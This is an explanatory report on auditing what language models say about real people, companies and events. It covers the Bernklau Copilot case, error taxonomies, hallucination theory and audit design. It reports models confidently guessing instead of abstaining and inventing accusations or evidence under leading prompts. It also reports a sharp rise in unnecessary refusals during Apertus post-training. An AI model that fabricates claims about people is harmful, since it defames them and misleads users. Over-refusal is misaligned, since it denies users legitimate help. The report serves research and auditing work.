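# Auditing what language models say about real people and organizations

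## What a false statement about a real person or organization is

Large language models are programs trained on large amounts of text to produce text. Chatbots such as OpenAI's ChatGPT and Microsoft's Copilot use them, as do the AI Overviews that Google shows above its search results. People use these systems to look up other people, companies and news events, and some of the answers are false. A false answer can link someone to a crime, lawsuit or death they had nothing to do with. Auditors try to find such statements by asking planned questions and checking the answers, rather than waiting for complaints.

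In August 2024 Copilot presented Martin Bernklau, a German court reporter, as the perpetrator of crimes he had covered. Bernklau had reported on trials at the Tübingen district court for decades. He typed his name and place of residence into the chatbot to see how his articles were doing online. According to a transcript of a German television report, published by the video translation company alugha, Copilot replied that a 54-year-old Martin Bernklau from Tübingen faced charges of abusing children and wards. In other answers it described him as a 37-year-old drug addict and hostage-taker, a fraudster who preyed on widows, and an escapee from a psychiatric institution. It also gave his real address, his telephone number and directions to his home.

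Bernklau filed a criminal complaint, but the authorities rejected it because no real person could count as the author of the statements, according to heise online's *Copilot turns a court reporter into a child molester*. A Bavarian data protection official then contacted Microsoft, and the false answers disappeared for three days and then came back. After that, Bernklau told The Register (*Microsoft Bing Copilot accuses reporter of crimes he covered*, 2024), Microsoft seemed to have blocked his name from Copilot completely, though the behavior kept changing "daily, even hourly". Nieman Lab's *A courts reporter wrote about a few trials* (2024) reproduced a prepared answer that a user in the United States was getting by 22 September, which described the error and cleared him. Magnussen and Böhme, in *Personal Data Accuracy is a Blind Spot in LLM Privacy Research*, point out that this kind of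 output filter can also do harm, because readers and possible employers may no longer find a journalist whose name a chatbot cannot mention.

As a test, Bernklau also entered the name of a criminal judge he knew in Tübingen. Copilot named the judge as the perpetrator in a sexual abuse case that the judge had decided a few weeks earlier.

### How a chatbot arrives at an answer

One way a chatbot can answer a question about a person is closed-book, using only its trained weights. These are numbers adjusted during training to predict which words are likely to follow others, and they are not a file of checked facts about each person. According to Simon Thorne, the computing lecturer who wrote the Nieman Lab article, the chatbot gave its answers about Bernklau because his byline had appeared for years next to words about abuse, violence and fraud, which made those the most probable words to go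 with his name. A strong association between a name and a crime does not show whether the person committed the crime or wrote about it.

The second way uses retrieval, in which software fetches documents, usually by web search, and gives them to the model before it answers. Copilot worked at least partly like this. Bernd Korz, alugha's founder, said in the television report that Copilot combined Bing search results with ChatGPT. Bernklau's account fits this, since Copilot had picked up a play about the mass murderer Fritz Haarmann from Bernklau's culture blog and wrongly named Bernklau as the play's author.

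Thorne and Korz trace the error to different places, and it is hard to tell from an answer alone which explanation is right. The Register's reporter asked Copilot for a list of his own articles and got titles that did not exist, but when he repeated the query, he got links to real articles. Magnussen and Böhme therefore ask researchers to be clear about where a failure arises. A search may fetch a page that is wrong, which the model then repeats accurately, or the model may garble a correct page. They would build a benchmark around the garbling, because there the model introduces the error. An auditor testing a finished product has reason to record both, since the person named suffers the same harm either way.

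### Named entities and entity audits

A named entity is a specific real person, organization or event that a text refers to by name. In an entity audit, an auditor asks a model a planned series of questions about named entities and checks the answers against evidence. The auditor starts from the names, whereas a general knowledge test starts from questions with settled answers and measures how many of them a model gets right. Almost nothing is public about some of the people named, and the best answer to a question about them may be "I don't know."

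The choice of names affects what a test can find. *WildHallucinations* (Zhao, Goyal and colleagues, 2024) tested 15 models on 7,919 entities taken from real conversations between users and chatbots. Half of the entities had no Wikipedia page, and the models consistently invented more about these, which a test drawn from an encyclopedia would have left out. *What Do LLMs Associate with Your Name?* (Staufer and Morehouse, 2026) came closer to a private individual's situation by examining which personal details eight models associate with people's names.

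Developers can also run a small entity audit before a release. *Apertus 1.5* (2026), a report on a family of open models, includes a test for "private person defamation" with prompts about a lawsuit that never existed. The release candidates almost always rejected the false premise, except in the test's one low-resource language, which has comparatively little text to train on.

### Eight ways of being wrong about a person

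Magnussen and Böhme call the generation of inaccurate personal data a "personal data accuracy failure" and sort these failures into eight dimensions. The examples below are theirs, and Alice is an invented person.

| Dimension | False statement | Truth |
|---|---|---|
| Fact | A former student accused Jonathan Turley of sexual harassment, according to a 2018 newspaper article | He has no connection with sexual harassment, and the reference is a fabrication |
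| Role | Martin Bernklau committed various crimes | He reported on them |
| Relation | Celina Euchner is the wife of the rapper Kontra K | She interviewed him |
| Identity | The actor Michael Jordan comes from Brooklyn | The athlete of that name does; the actor comes from Santa Ana |
| Time | Nicola Sturgeon, Scotland's first minister, launched an independence campaign in December 2024 | She resigned as first minister in February 2023 |
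| Location | Alice lives in the United Kingdom | She lives in Cambridge, Massachusetts |
| Context | Bob Marley said in an interview that he shot a sheriff | The line comes from his song |
| Inference | Alice is a woman and a mother | She is a woman but not a mother |

An error counts as one of role only if the event happened and the person had some part in it, and as one of relation only if the two parties have a real connection. If the model invents the connection, the error is one of fact. A single sentence can contain more than one kind of error. For example, Clyde Vanel, a member of the New York State Assembly, had called for another politician to resign over sexual harassment. In the false version, Vanel was the accused (an error of role) and had lost his committee assignments (an error of fact).

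Inference is the hard dimension to audit because it includes moral judgments, which no record can prove or disprove. *AI Gossip* (Krueger and Osler, 2025) discusses the technology reporter Kevin Roose, who published an unsettling conversation with Microsoft's Bing chatbot in 2023. Readers later sent him screenshots of other chatbots disparaging him. Google's Gemini criticized his "focus on sensationalism", and a long tirade from Meta's Llama 3 ended with "I hate Kevin Roose". The likely cause is that online discussion of the Bing episode entered the training data of later models. Magnussen and Böhme's own example is the sentence "Bob is a cruel person", which they contrast only with the statement that there is no information about Bob's character. An auditor can mark such a sentence as unsupported, but hardly as false.

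### Why some of these failures are not hallucinations

Researchers usually call plausible but untrue output hallucination. Magnussen and Böhme hold that the word does not cover their whole list. They compare three influential papers that define the term differently. Bang and colleagues give the narrowest definition, which is output that conflicts with the model's training data or with material in the prompt. The Sturgeon error may not be a hallucination by that definition. If the training text came from her time in office, the model has accurately reproduced text that is now out of date. The same reasoning applies if the training text was false when it was written.

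Another gap is that none of the three papers deals with confusion between people who share a name. Leaving out context can also make an accurate statement false. "Eve killed Alice" can be an accurate report of a video game, but it becomes an accusation of murder if the game isn't mentioned.

Part of this disagreement is over the word "hallucination". Much less of the taxonomy would fall outside a definition as wide as the one in Cossio (2025), *A comprehensive taxonomy of hallucinations in Large Language Models*, which lists temporal disorientation and defamation as forms of hallucination. But the definition matters for an audit, because a test that looks only for conflicts with the training data will miss stale or misattributed statements, which can do the person just as much harm. Remedies differ too, since removing outdated data may fix a stale fact, but telling two namesakes apart is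 harder. Magnussen and Böhme also want developers to penalize wrong answers about people more heavily than other wrong answers, and to train models to refuse when they are uncertain. That requires separating errors about people from the far more numerous errors about everything else.

### Companies and events

The taxonomy covers only natural persons, but most of it extends easily to organizations. After the crash of Air India Flight 171 in June 2025, a Google AI Overview identified the aircraft, a Boeing 787, as an Airbus A330. This counts as an error of fact because the summary invented a connection between Airbus and the crash. Ars Technica's *AI Overviews hallucinates that Airbus, not Boeing, involved in fatal Air India* (2025) speculates that the error arose because many articles on the crash mentioned Airbus as Boeing's main competitor. If so, the mechanism resembles that in Bernklau's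 case, where the name also appeared in the coverage but in a different role. When the site's staff ran similar searches, some summaries named Boeing, some Airbus and some a mixture of the two.

An auditor checking a statement about an event first has to ask whether the event happened, whereas a person's existence is seldom in question. In January 2026 the chief constable of West Midlands Police in England apologized to members of Parliament because the intelligence behind a decision to ban Maccabi Tel Aviv fans had included a match against West Ham that never took place. The Guardian's *West Midlands police chief apologises after AI error* (2026) reported that the match came from Copilot. If the event is real, the auditor still has to ask who was involved and in what role. The Airbus summary was wrong about who was involved, and Copilot's answers about Bernklau were wrong about his role,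 since he was involved in those trials as the reporter.

### Trivial and damaging errors

A plain count of errors treats a wrong graduation year and an invented conviction alike, though they affect the person very differently. In December 2025 the Canadian fiddler Ashley MacIsaac lost a concert because its hosts, the Sipekne'katik First Nation, had read online that he had convictions related to internet luring and sexual assault. An AI Overview had mixed up his biography with that of another man with the same last name, according to The Globe and Mail's *Fiddler Ashley MacIsaac has show cancelled over Google AI-generated misinformation* (2025). The First Nation apologized, and MacIsaac has since sued Google, according to the OECD's *Canadian Musician Sues Google Over AI-Generated Defamation* (2026).

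The type of error does not settle how serious it is. The mix-up over the actor Michael Jordan's birthplace and the mix-up over MacIsaac are both errors of identity, but only the second led to someone losing work. A more useful test is whether someone who believed the statement would treat the person differently, for example by refusing to hire them, lend to them or let them into a building. By that test, some errors that accuse nobody are also damaging, such as a false report of a person's death or a mistake in credit data that lowers a person's score. Surrounding details can add to the danger even when they are true, as Bernklau's correct home address did when it appeared with the false accusations. It therefore makes sense for an auditor to grade severity separately from truth, and to grade it on the whole answer as a reader would see it.

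### Why lists of cases give no rate

Magnussen and Böhme looked for documented failures in three public databases of AI incidents, in the complaints of the Austrian privacy group noyb, and in the legal and technical literature. They found very few, so they also drew on studies of known weaknesses in language models to fill out their taxonomy. In many of the documented cases, somebody had already made a legal complaint or complained to the provider. The better-known cases came to light this way: Arve Hjalmar Holmen of Norway, whom ChatGPT falsely called a murderer, through a data protection complaint; Mark Walters and Robby Starbuck in the United States through lawsuits; and the Australian whistleblower Brian Hood through the threat of a lawsuit.

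They believe that many more cases go unreported, and the stories of those affected make this plausible. Bernklau found the accusations only because he happened to look himself up, and he hesitated for a long time to go public because he feared spreading the slander. MacIsaac learned of the accusations against him through a cancelled booking. He now worries that earlier promoters may have passed him over for the same reason without telling him.

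Larger collections have the same limit. *RealHarm* (Le Jeune, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reviewed publicly reported incidents with AI applications and found that misinformation was the most common category of hazard. This finding cannot be turned into an error rate, because nobody knows how many answers about people the same systems gave over the same period, or how many false ones went unnoticed.

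## Why models invent facts about particular names

Language models rarely misspell a word, but they often give the wrong birthday for a little-known person. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) traces this difference to the kind of fact involved. Spelling follows patterns that a model can learn from other words, but birthdays are arbitrary, so knowing a million of them does not help to predict the next one. Many other details about a person, such as a dissertation title, are nearly as arbitrary.

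### Facts that appear only once

Developers build a chatbot in two stages. Pretraining produces a base model, which has learned to predict the text in a very large collection. In post-training, developers adjust the base model to answer questions, follow instructions and avoid falsehoods. Kalai and colleagues first ask how many errors a base model would make even if its training text contained none.

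"Why Language Models Hallucinate" starts from a simpler task, sorting possible answers into valid and invalid ones. Any language model can do this if we count the answers it gives a probability above some threshold as valid. The paper proves that when a base model writes answers, its error rate is at least about twice its error rate on the sorting task. If a person's birthday is missing from the training text, the model cannot tell the right date from the 364 wrong ones, so it will also get the date wrong when it writes one.

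For arbitrary facts they prove a more specific bound. It assumes that each question has one correct answer, which chance picks from a set of possible answers independently of all other questions. It also assumes that the training text is free of errors and that users ask about each fact as often as the training text mentions it. Let N be the number of training examples and s the number of questions that the training text answers exactly once, divided by N. Let E be the number of wrong answers to each question, and δ the model's miscalibration (explained below). Then, with a probability of at least 99 percent:

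error rate ≥ s − 2/E − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

Suppose a model learns from 100 million statements of birthdays, and 20 million of them give a birthday that appears nowhere else. Then s is 20 percent, the second term is 2/364, or about 0.5 percent, and the third is about 1.5 percent. If δ is zero, the model will get at least 18 percent of birthday questions wrong. With only a million statements, the third term grows to about 12 percent, and the minimum error rate drops to 8 percent. The rule of thumb that 20 percent of facts seen once means 20 percent errors therefore holds only for large collections of text.

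The denominator of s is the number of statements, not people. If 50 people's birthdays appear once each and another 50 people's appear nine times each, half of the people appear only once, but they account for only 50 of the 500 statements, so s is 10 percent.

Facts seen only once set the floor, even though a model could memorize them, because their share indicates how much the model has never seen. The idea goes back to Alan Turing, who used the share of items seen exactly once in a sample to estimate the chance that the next item will be new. If 20 of a birdwatcher's last 100 sightings were of species seen only that one time, the chance that the next bird will be a new species is about 20 percent. In the same way, a model could remember every birthday in its training text and still fail on the 20 percent of questions about people it has never come across.

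The model could avoid these errors by answering "I don't know", but pretraining discourages this by pushing the model toward calibration, which roughly means that its probabilities match how often things occur in the text. If the text usually states a birthday where one could appear, a calibrated model will usually state one too. δ measures the mismatch at one probability threshold. A model that answered "I don't know" to everything would make no errors, but it would fit the text badly and its δ would be large. The floor therefore applies to base models, and Kalai and colleagues reject the common claim that hallucination is inevitable for all language models.

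Adam Kalai and Santosh Vempala proved an earlier version of the bound, without questions or abstentions, in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023). Miao and Kearns tested that version in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration* (2025). They trained very simple models, which predict each item only from the one before it, on 10,000 statements about films. As the share of facts seen only once rose from 0 to 100 percent, the share of false statements rose from about 0 to about 50 percent. Miscalibration also rose, which may be why the share of false statements stayed well below 100 percent.

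Miao and Kearns then trained small language models on invented biographies and found that these models also made fewer false statements when the training text repeated more of its facts. Giving 5 percent of the biographies ten times the weight late in training cut false statements by roughly 40 percent in one model, T5-Small, without harming its accuracy on direct questions. It also made the model less calibrated, as the theory would predict. But the same late repetition increased false statements in two versions of GPT-2, whose design is closer to that of today's chatbots. The experiments therefore support the link between rare facts and errors, but whether late repetition reduces those errors depends on the model.

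A low value of s does not guarantee accuracy either. Books and articles usually appear many times in training text, yet invented references are a well-known problem. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), the version of their paper published in *Nature*, suggests that neural networks may store lists of books and articles less reliably than a database would. The bound also treats all errors alike. It gives a reason to expect more errors about people who seldom appear in text, but it does not predict whether an error will be a wrong date or an invented conviction.

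### Why models guess instead of abstaining

Post-training could teach a model to abstain instead of guessing, but Kalai and colleagues argue that the usual way of grading models discourages this. Most benchmarks give one point for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong answer or an "I don't know". Even a guess at a birthday, with a 1 in 365 chance of being right, therefore scores better on average than abstaining. Of the ten influential benchmarks they reviewed, nine gave no credit for abstaining and the tenth gave partial credit.

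OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025), which announced the research, compares two of the company's models on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions:

| Model | Abstained | Correct | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-5-thinking-mini | 52% | 22% | 26% |
| o4-mini | 1% | 24% | 75% |

o4-mini's accuracy was two points higher, but it gave almost three times as many wrong answers. Of the questions each model answered, gpt-5-thinking-mini got 46 percent right and o4-mini 24 percent. If each wrong answer subtracted a point, gpt-5-thinking-mini would score −4 percent and o4-mini −51 percent. The comparison shows that accuracy scores don't distinguish wrong answers from unanswered questions. It doesn't show that accuracy scores caused o4-mini to guess, because the two models differ in many other ways.

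A later experiment by Kalai and colleagues comes closer to testing the incentive. As a simple safeguard, Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5 each answered every question twice and abstained if they judged their two answers inconsistent. This reduced errors in all four models but also reduced accuracy, which fell from 49 to 42 percent for GPT-5. A developer who looked only at accuracy would have rejected the safeguard, but with a penalty of one point for each wrong answer, it raised GPT-5's score from 5 to 28 percent.

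Kalai and colleagues propose stating the penalty in the question itself, so that a model can judge whether to guess. If a wrong answer loses three points and a right one gains one, guessing raises the expected score only when the chance of being right is above 75 percent. The four models abstained more when the stated penalty was higher, but not enough. At penalties of three and nine points, all four scored below zero without the safeguard, so they would have scored higher by never answering. This is direct evidence of overconfidence. Developers' reliance on accuracy scores could plausibly have caused it, but the experiment did not vary how the models were trained.

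### Signals for a familiar name

A model needs some internal signal of whether it can recall facts about a person in order to abstain at the right moments. Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, found such signals in Google's Gemma 2 and Meta's Llama 3.1, two families of models with public weights. They asked the models about basketball players, films, cities and songs, and counted an entity as known if a model got at least two facts about it right and as unknown if it got every fact wrong. To look for features active for only one group, they used sparse autoencoders, which break a model's internal activity into many separate features.

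Some features separated known from unknown entities well across all four types of entity. In the smallest Gemma 2 model, the feature for known entities was active on "Michael Jordan" and the film *12 Angry Men*, while the feature for unknown entities was active on the misspelled "Michael Joordan" and the invented "20 Angry Men". As a check, the researchers tried 283 songs released after the models' training data ended, and the feature for unknown entities was more often active on these.

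Ferrando and colleagues then changed the strength of the features artificially, a technique called steering. When they strengthened the feature for unknown entities, the chat version of the model declined to answer nearly all of 100 questions about unknown entities, as well as a question about a famous basketball player. When they strengthened the feature for known entities, the model invented facts about Wilson Brown, a nonexistent player it had previously declined to answer about. The features also affected how strongly later parts of the model attended to the name when retrieving facts about it. The researchers had found these features in the base model, which suggests that post-training used a distinction that pretraining had already produced.

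Steering shows that a feature can control behavior, but not that the model relies on it in ordinary use. The researchers had pushed the features far beyond their normal values. Che and Li (2026), in *Does the Model Use the Feature?*, repeated the experiment on the smallest Gemma 2 chat model. They confirmed that the features separate known from unknown entities and that strong steering changes behavior, raising abstention from 33 to 79 percent. But when they set the feature for unknown entities to a high value within its normal range, abstention rose by only 1.5 percentage points, which could be chance.

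They also copied feature values between matched questions about known and unknown entities. Copying the unknown-entity feature's value into questions about known entities reproduced only 12 percent of the normal difference in abstention. The figure for the known-entity feature was 5 percent, and neither result was clearly different from zero. A broader measure of familiarity, which combined activity across many features, had larger effects, but these differed between models. In Llama, adding it reproduced 89 percent of the difference, while removing it eliminated only 7 percent. In Gemma, adding it reproduced 27 percent and removing it eliminated 61 percent.

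Another test compared two names for the same thing, such as the video game *Battlefield Play4Free* and its abbreviation BFP4F. Accuracy was 11 points higher with the common names than with the rare ones. Copying the model's entire internal state at the end of the common name into the question with the rare name produced almost all of this gain, but copying only the feature for known entities produced none. The internal state therefore contains information about a familiar name that helps the model answer correctly, and the known-entity feature carries little of it. All of these results come from small models, and larger commercial ones may work differently.

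Models also differ in what they do with an unfamiliar name. *The Model Knows Your Project, Not You* (2026) tested how well a panel of models recognized people's names. Some models often declined to answer about little-known people, while others always wrote a confident biography. Asking a model whether it knows someone is not a reliable safeguard. When Ferrando and colleagues asked the smallest Gemma 2 model whether it was sure it knew an entity, it leaned toward "yes" even for those it did not know.

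### When a name is only half familiar

Many of the people an auditor will ask about are neither famous nor completely unfamiliar to the model. It may have seen a name often enough to recognize it and learn the person's profession, but not the particular fact in the question. Recognizing the name could make the model less likely to abstain, so that it confidently invents an answer that fits what it has learned about the person. The answer would sound convincing because it is partly based on accurate information.

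Chatbots' answers about Adam Kalai fit this account. Kalai and colleagues asked three chatbots for the title of his dissertation. All three gave titles about algorithms or machine learning, his field, but none had the right title or year. ChatGPT answered "Boosting, Online Algorithms, and Other Topics in Machine Learning". DeepSeek-V3 also gave three different wrong birthdays for him in three attempts, even though the researchers had asked it to answer only if it knew the date.

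Nobody measured the chatbots' internal signals in these examples, so half-recognition is an inference from the answers. Ferrando and colleagues did not test it in their main experiment either, because they discarded entities that a model knew only a little about. They did find a different feature in an older Gemma chat model that helped to predict wrong answers before the model gave them. It scored 0.73 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The model had answered these questions rather than declining, so a model can have an internal sign of a likely error and still answer.

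### Names that appear alongside crime

Simon Thorne's explanation of the Bernklau case is that the reporter's name had become associated with the crimes he covered. The same explanation could apply to judges, prosecutors and others whose work puts their names next to other people's crimes.

*Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2026) describes this kind of shortcut mathematically. It counts how often a key appears with each of several tasks in the training text, and uses the shares as the model's starting probabilities. As a rough application to names, suppose that 100 passages mention a reporter, 90 describing a defendant's crimes and 10 describing the reporter's own work. The model would start with a 90 percent probability that a passage with this name is about crime. It answers correctly only if the less common information about the reporter's role outweighs that probability.

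The wording of a question can make a model more likely to invent facts. *Why and How LLMs Hallucinate* (2025) attributes many hallucinations to learned associations between pieces of text, and notes that a false premise can strengthen an association with the wrong answer. By that reasoning, asking what crime a reporter committed should be riskier than asking who the reporter is, because the first question adds another link between the name and crime.

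This work makes the explanation of Bernklau's case plausible but does not establish it, because Copilot also used search results and outsiders cannot inspect its training text or weights. Copilot's similar error about the Tübingen judge suggests a pattern, though two examples from the same product and the same court are weak evidence. Researchers could test the explanation by training copies of one model on invented court reports, changing only how often each name appears as the reporter or as the defendant. Miao and Kearns's invented biographies show that researchers can control training text in this way.

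### People and firms with similar names

A model can also write a false biography without inventing anything, by combining true facts about several people who share a name. For example, it might give one person's birthplace and another's career. *Merging Facts, Crafting Fallacies* (2024) shows how to prompt models into combining facts this way. Its test set contains 500 names that Wikipedia lists as ambiguous, which belong to an average of 4.6 entities each.

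Models keep namesakes apart to some extent. *On Entity Identification in Language Models* (2025) examined the internal representations of five models to test whether mentions of the same entity were grouped together and mentions of different entities stayed separate. The models scored between 0.66 and 0.9 on measures where 1 is perfect. The separation is substantial but incomplete, and a short question that contains only a name gives the model little to separate people by. Adding a profession or a town should help if the model has linked that detail to the right person.

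The experiment with ambiguous names shows that merging happens in biographies of people. The same thing probably happens to firms with similar names, especially when one appears in far more text than the other, but the experiment cannot show how often. It also cannot show what caused a merger in a particular product. In Ashley MacIsaac's case, for example, the model may have confused the two men while summarizing, or the search may have returned a page about the wrong one.

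## Choosing the names, the questions and the number of runs

In an entity audit, the auditor first chooses a list of names, then decides what to ask about each one, which version of the system to ask, and how many times to ask each question. If the list contains only celebrities, the audit will miss most of the errors that come from rare or shared names.

### Whose names to include

An average error rate depends heavily on the mix of names, so it helps to sort the names into groups and report each group's error rate separately. A general audit could cover well-known people, obscure people with some public record, private persons, people with common names, and companies of different sizes.

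Zhao and colleagues collected names from real conversations with chatbots, used a language model to remove names with more than one meaning, and dropped entities for which a Google search returned no usable page. This made answers easier to check automatically, but it excluded namesakes and people with no public record, both of which an entity audit needs to include. The researchers estimated how rare each name was by using a small model, Llama 3 8B, to calculate how improbable the name was on its own. This works for names without a Wikipedia page, but it measures the rarity of the words rather than of the person. "John Smith" would count as common even if that John Smith were unknown.

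The sample should include private people because obscurity does not protect them from false statements. *Where's the Liability in Harmful AI Speech?* (2023) reported that popular models of the time would generate false speech "about most of us". But an auditor often cannot find out the truth about a private person. Staufer, Morehouse and colleagues (2026) describe one solution in *Human-Centred LLM Privacy Audits*, where 303 residents of EU countries tested their own names and judged the answers.

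The same project tested 100 famous people and 100 invented names. The invented names provide a baseline, because a model cannot have learned anything about a person who does not exist. Most of the eight models still gave some confident answers about the invented people, such as "ambidextrous" for handedness and "+1" for a phone number. If a model gives the same answer about a real person, that answer is probably a default guess.

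For shared names, the auditor has to decide how much context to add. "Jane Doe from Stuttgart" identifies the person better than the name alone, but Staufer and colleagues warn that the extra detail can also steer a model toward stereotypes. Asking both ways is safer, because the auditor can then see what a stranger would get from the bare name and whether the model can tell the namesakes apart when given more context.

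It is unclear whether large or small companies fare worse. Varga (2026), in *Per-Entity Bias Mapping for AI Visibility*, asked two models about 50 prominent and 50 little-known Hungarian firms. About 53 percent of the sources the models cited for prominent firms were fabricated, compared with 38 percent for little-known ones. Research on rare facts would suggest the opposite, but an invented source is not the same as a false statement about a firm. The paper also gives two different values for the same statistical test, so the result needs confirmation.

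An audit should include real incidents as well as invented ones. If every lawsuit in it is invented, a model that denies all lawsuits will get a perfect score. *Evaluating Reasoning Models for Queries with Presuppositions* (Sathyanathan, Vasisht and Pruthi, 2026) found a milder version of this problem when testing models on about 13,000 true and false claims. Switching on step-by-step reasoning in one model, Qwen 3 8B, raised its accuracy on false claims from 55 to 67 percent but lowered its accuracy on true claims from 77 to 70 percent. A test with only false claims would have shown only the improvement. Real incidents are also needed to test whether a model confuses people's roles, such as by naming a judge or reporter as the defendant.

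### What each type of question can show

| Question | Example | What the answers can show | What they cannot show |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open | Who is X? | What the model states about X without any hint | Whether it would repeat a particular accusation if asked |
| Specific | Where did X study? | Whether it knows a fact, guesses or abstains | Errors on topics the auditor did not think of |
| Accusatory | X scam | What a suspicious searcher would read | How often people without that suspicion would read it |
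| False-premise | Tell me about the lawsuit against X | Whether it rejects an invented event | Whether it would have invented the event by itself |

Zhao and colleagues used an open question, asking each model to write in a paragraph what it knew about the entity. Open questions are the best test of unprompted accusations, but they don't fix the topics, so two models' answers may cover quite different parts of a person's life. A short, vague answer can also have fewer errors than a detailed one but be less useful.

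Specific questions make models easier to compare. But a person may have several employers, or may have moved house since the training text was written, so the auditor should list all acceptable answers in advance. Staufer and Morehouse used up to five versions of each statement because small changes in phrasing can strongly affect the output. If an auditor uses only one version, an apparent difference between two people may come from how the question fits their names.

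An accusatory query such as "X scam" may lead the model to associate "scam" with X, even though the query doesn't claim that X did anything wrong. People plausibly type such queries before they pay a company or hire someone, and a Munich court case covered later involves "scam" searches. The auditor needs to know about any real complaints, because repeating them accurately is not an error.

People often ask questions that rest on mistakes, so false-premise questions are less artificial than they can look. *Two Axes of LLM Abstention* (2026) used real questions from a Reddit forum where people ask for simple explanations, and about a quarter of them had a false premise. Models answered the false-premise questions as fluently as the sound ones. Asking a model directly whether a question was sound did little to tell the two kinds apart. On average, Qwen2.5-7B scored the sound questions 0.93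 and the false-premise ones 0.84. An auditor would need records of real queries to find out how often people ask about lawsuits that never happened, because the forum figure doesn't measure that.

### Why leading questions need a separate rate

Sathyanathan and colleagues wrote requests about each claim at five levels of pressure. The first was neutral and assumed nothing, the second hinted that the user believed the claim, and the third referred to evidence for it. The fourth asked for an article supporting the claim, and the fifth demanded one with citations. The models agreed more often as the pressure rose, whether the claim was true or false. When they used reasoning, they failed to challenge 26 to 42 percent of false claims, averaged over all levels. At the highest level, they failed to challenge 37 to 70 percent.

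At the top two levels, the user wants persuasive writing rather than an answer, so the task changes as well as the premise. Sathyanathan and colleagues read 240 failed answers and found fabricated evidence in about 12 percent, almost all at these two levels. An audit should therefore count requests to write an accusation separately from questions that only assume one. The claims were about health, science and general knowledge, so the percentages may not hold for accusations against people, though the effect of pressure probably does.

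NewsGuard, a company that tracks false claims in the news, already separates its results this way. Its *AI False Claims Monitor* tests each chatbot on ten false claims, using three prompts for each: a neutral question from an "innocent" user, a "leading" question worded as if the claim were true, and a request from a "malign" user trying to produce misinformation. NewsGuard reported that in an April 2026 test in French, Mistral's Le Chat repeated the false claim in response to one of ten innocent prompts, seven of ten leading prompts and nine of ten malign prompts.

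The combined rate is 57 percent, but it depends on NewsGuard's decision to use equal numbers of each type of prompt. If 90 percent of real users asked neutrally, 9 percent asked leading questions and 1 percent were malign, the same results would give a rate of only 16 percent. Readers can't calculate this from the 57 percent alone. The groups are also small, so one error in ten answers is compatible with a true rate anywhere from below 1 percent to about 45 percent.

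Critics have objected that the leading and malign prompts are designed to provoke falsehoods. NewsGuard's *Frequently Asked Questions About Our Methodology* says this is deliberate, because some users come to chatbots with an agenda or a mistaken belief. That is a good reason to include such prompts, but it doesn't justify averaging their results with those from neutral prompts. A person deciding whether to worry about ordinary searches for their name needs the rate of falsehoods for neutral prompts, while a developer deciding whether a safeguard works also needs the rate for leading prompts.

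The boundary between leading and neutral questions can be unclear. According to The Decoder's *Mistral's Le Chat spreads Iran war disinformation*, one of the leading prompts asked whether the German politician Friedrich Merz had bought a Boeing as a bunker-busting plane because of the Iran war. Some auditors would call this a neutral yes-or-no question. If auditors publish the exact wording, readers can sort the questions differently and recalculate the rates.

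### The Apertus 1.5 test

*From Open Text Models to Open Multimodal Reasoners* (Xu, Turki and colleagues, 2026), the technical report on Apertus 1.5, gives details of the private-person defamation test mentioned earlier. The team tested all the candidate models by hand, and the results helped them decide whether to release the models.

The test starts from a threat model, a description of who could be harmed and how. Here, a user looks up a real person and gets an answer that is partly wrong and damaging. The user has no bad intentions, unlike the attackers in most of the report's other safety tests. The team looked for two failures. In the first, the model invents a lawsuit, which the team tried to provoke with a two-stage prompt about a case that did not exist. In the second, the model writes a biography with enough correct details to identify a private person but false information about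 their life.

The two failures need different questions because a biography request shows which claims a model adds unprompted, while the lawsuit prompt shows whether it treats a false accusation as true. The report does not give the wording of the two stages, but an auditor could build a similar test by asking first who the person is and then about the lawsuit. The first answer would also show whether the model had identified the right person.

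The team asked its questions in English, German, French, Italian and Serbian written in Cyrillic. They included Serbian because many people in Switzerland use it and it is a low-resource language with a different alphabet. In the biography test, results varied widely between languages and names. The models refused in the vast majority of cases, and otherwise added disclaimers or wrote something that readers could not reasonably connect with a real person. They rejected the invented lawsuit almost every time, except in Serbian. Xu and colleagues considered these results better than those of other widely used open models and did not block the release.

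Besides the weakness on defamation, the models failed to warn users consistently about harmful health advice in Serbian and refused fewer questions about weapons. This suggests that safety training carried over poorly to the language in general. But Serbian differed from the other languages in both its alphabet and the amount of training text, so the test cannot separate the effects of the two. Repeating the questions in Serbian's Latin alphabet would help to separate them.

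Scarce training text is unlikely to explain every difference between languages. *AI Misinformation Monitor* (Sadeghi, Labbe and colleagues, 2025) found that ten leading chatbots made more false claims in Russian, Chinese and Spanish than in English, although all three languages have plenty of text. It reported failure rates above 50 percent for Russian and Chinese, but these rates also count non-responses as failures. That would be a mistake in an audit of private persons, where abstaining is often the best answer.

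The Apertus summary doesn't give the number of names, prompts or runs, so its "quasi-universal" rejection cannot be turned into an error rate. It also doesn't mention questions about real lawsuits, which would show whether the models were responding to the false premise or simply refusing. The models had become much more likely to refuse in general, which is a good reason to include real incidents as a control. On a set of prompts that tests for unnecessary refusals, the smaller model's refusal rate rose from 4 percent early in post-training to 82 percent at the end, and the larger model's rose from 3 to 68 percent. Some of these prompts deserve a refusal, so only the trend is meaningful.

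### Testing the product and the programming interface

Researchers usually send their questions through a programming interface (API), which lets software query a model directly. Members of the public mostly use a website or an app, where the company adds components such as a system prompt (instructions the user does not see), web search, output filters, and a memory of earlier conversations. The answer may also depend on the user's location.

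In *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces*, Wang, Baumann and colleagues (2026) sent identical questions to ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini through their chatbot and programming interfaces. They tested seven systems on nine benchmarks and ran each question five times. They turned off memory and, where possible, search, and opened a new chat for every question. Accuracy was still 3.4 percentage points higher on average through the programming interface, and repeated answers were more consistent.

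They then tried to reproduce the behavior of the products by adding publicly circulated versions of the products' system prompts. This reduced the average size of the accuracy gap only from 6.5 to 6.4 points in the five systems they tested. These figures are larger than 3.4 because they ignore which version did better. Changing the settings that control randomness had no significant effect on accuracy either. The researchers could not confirm that each company used the same model in both places, so the cause of the gap remains unclear.

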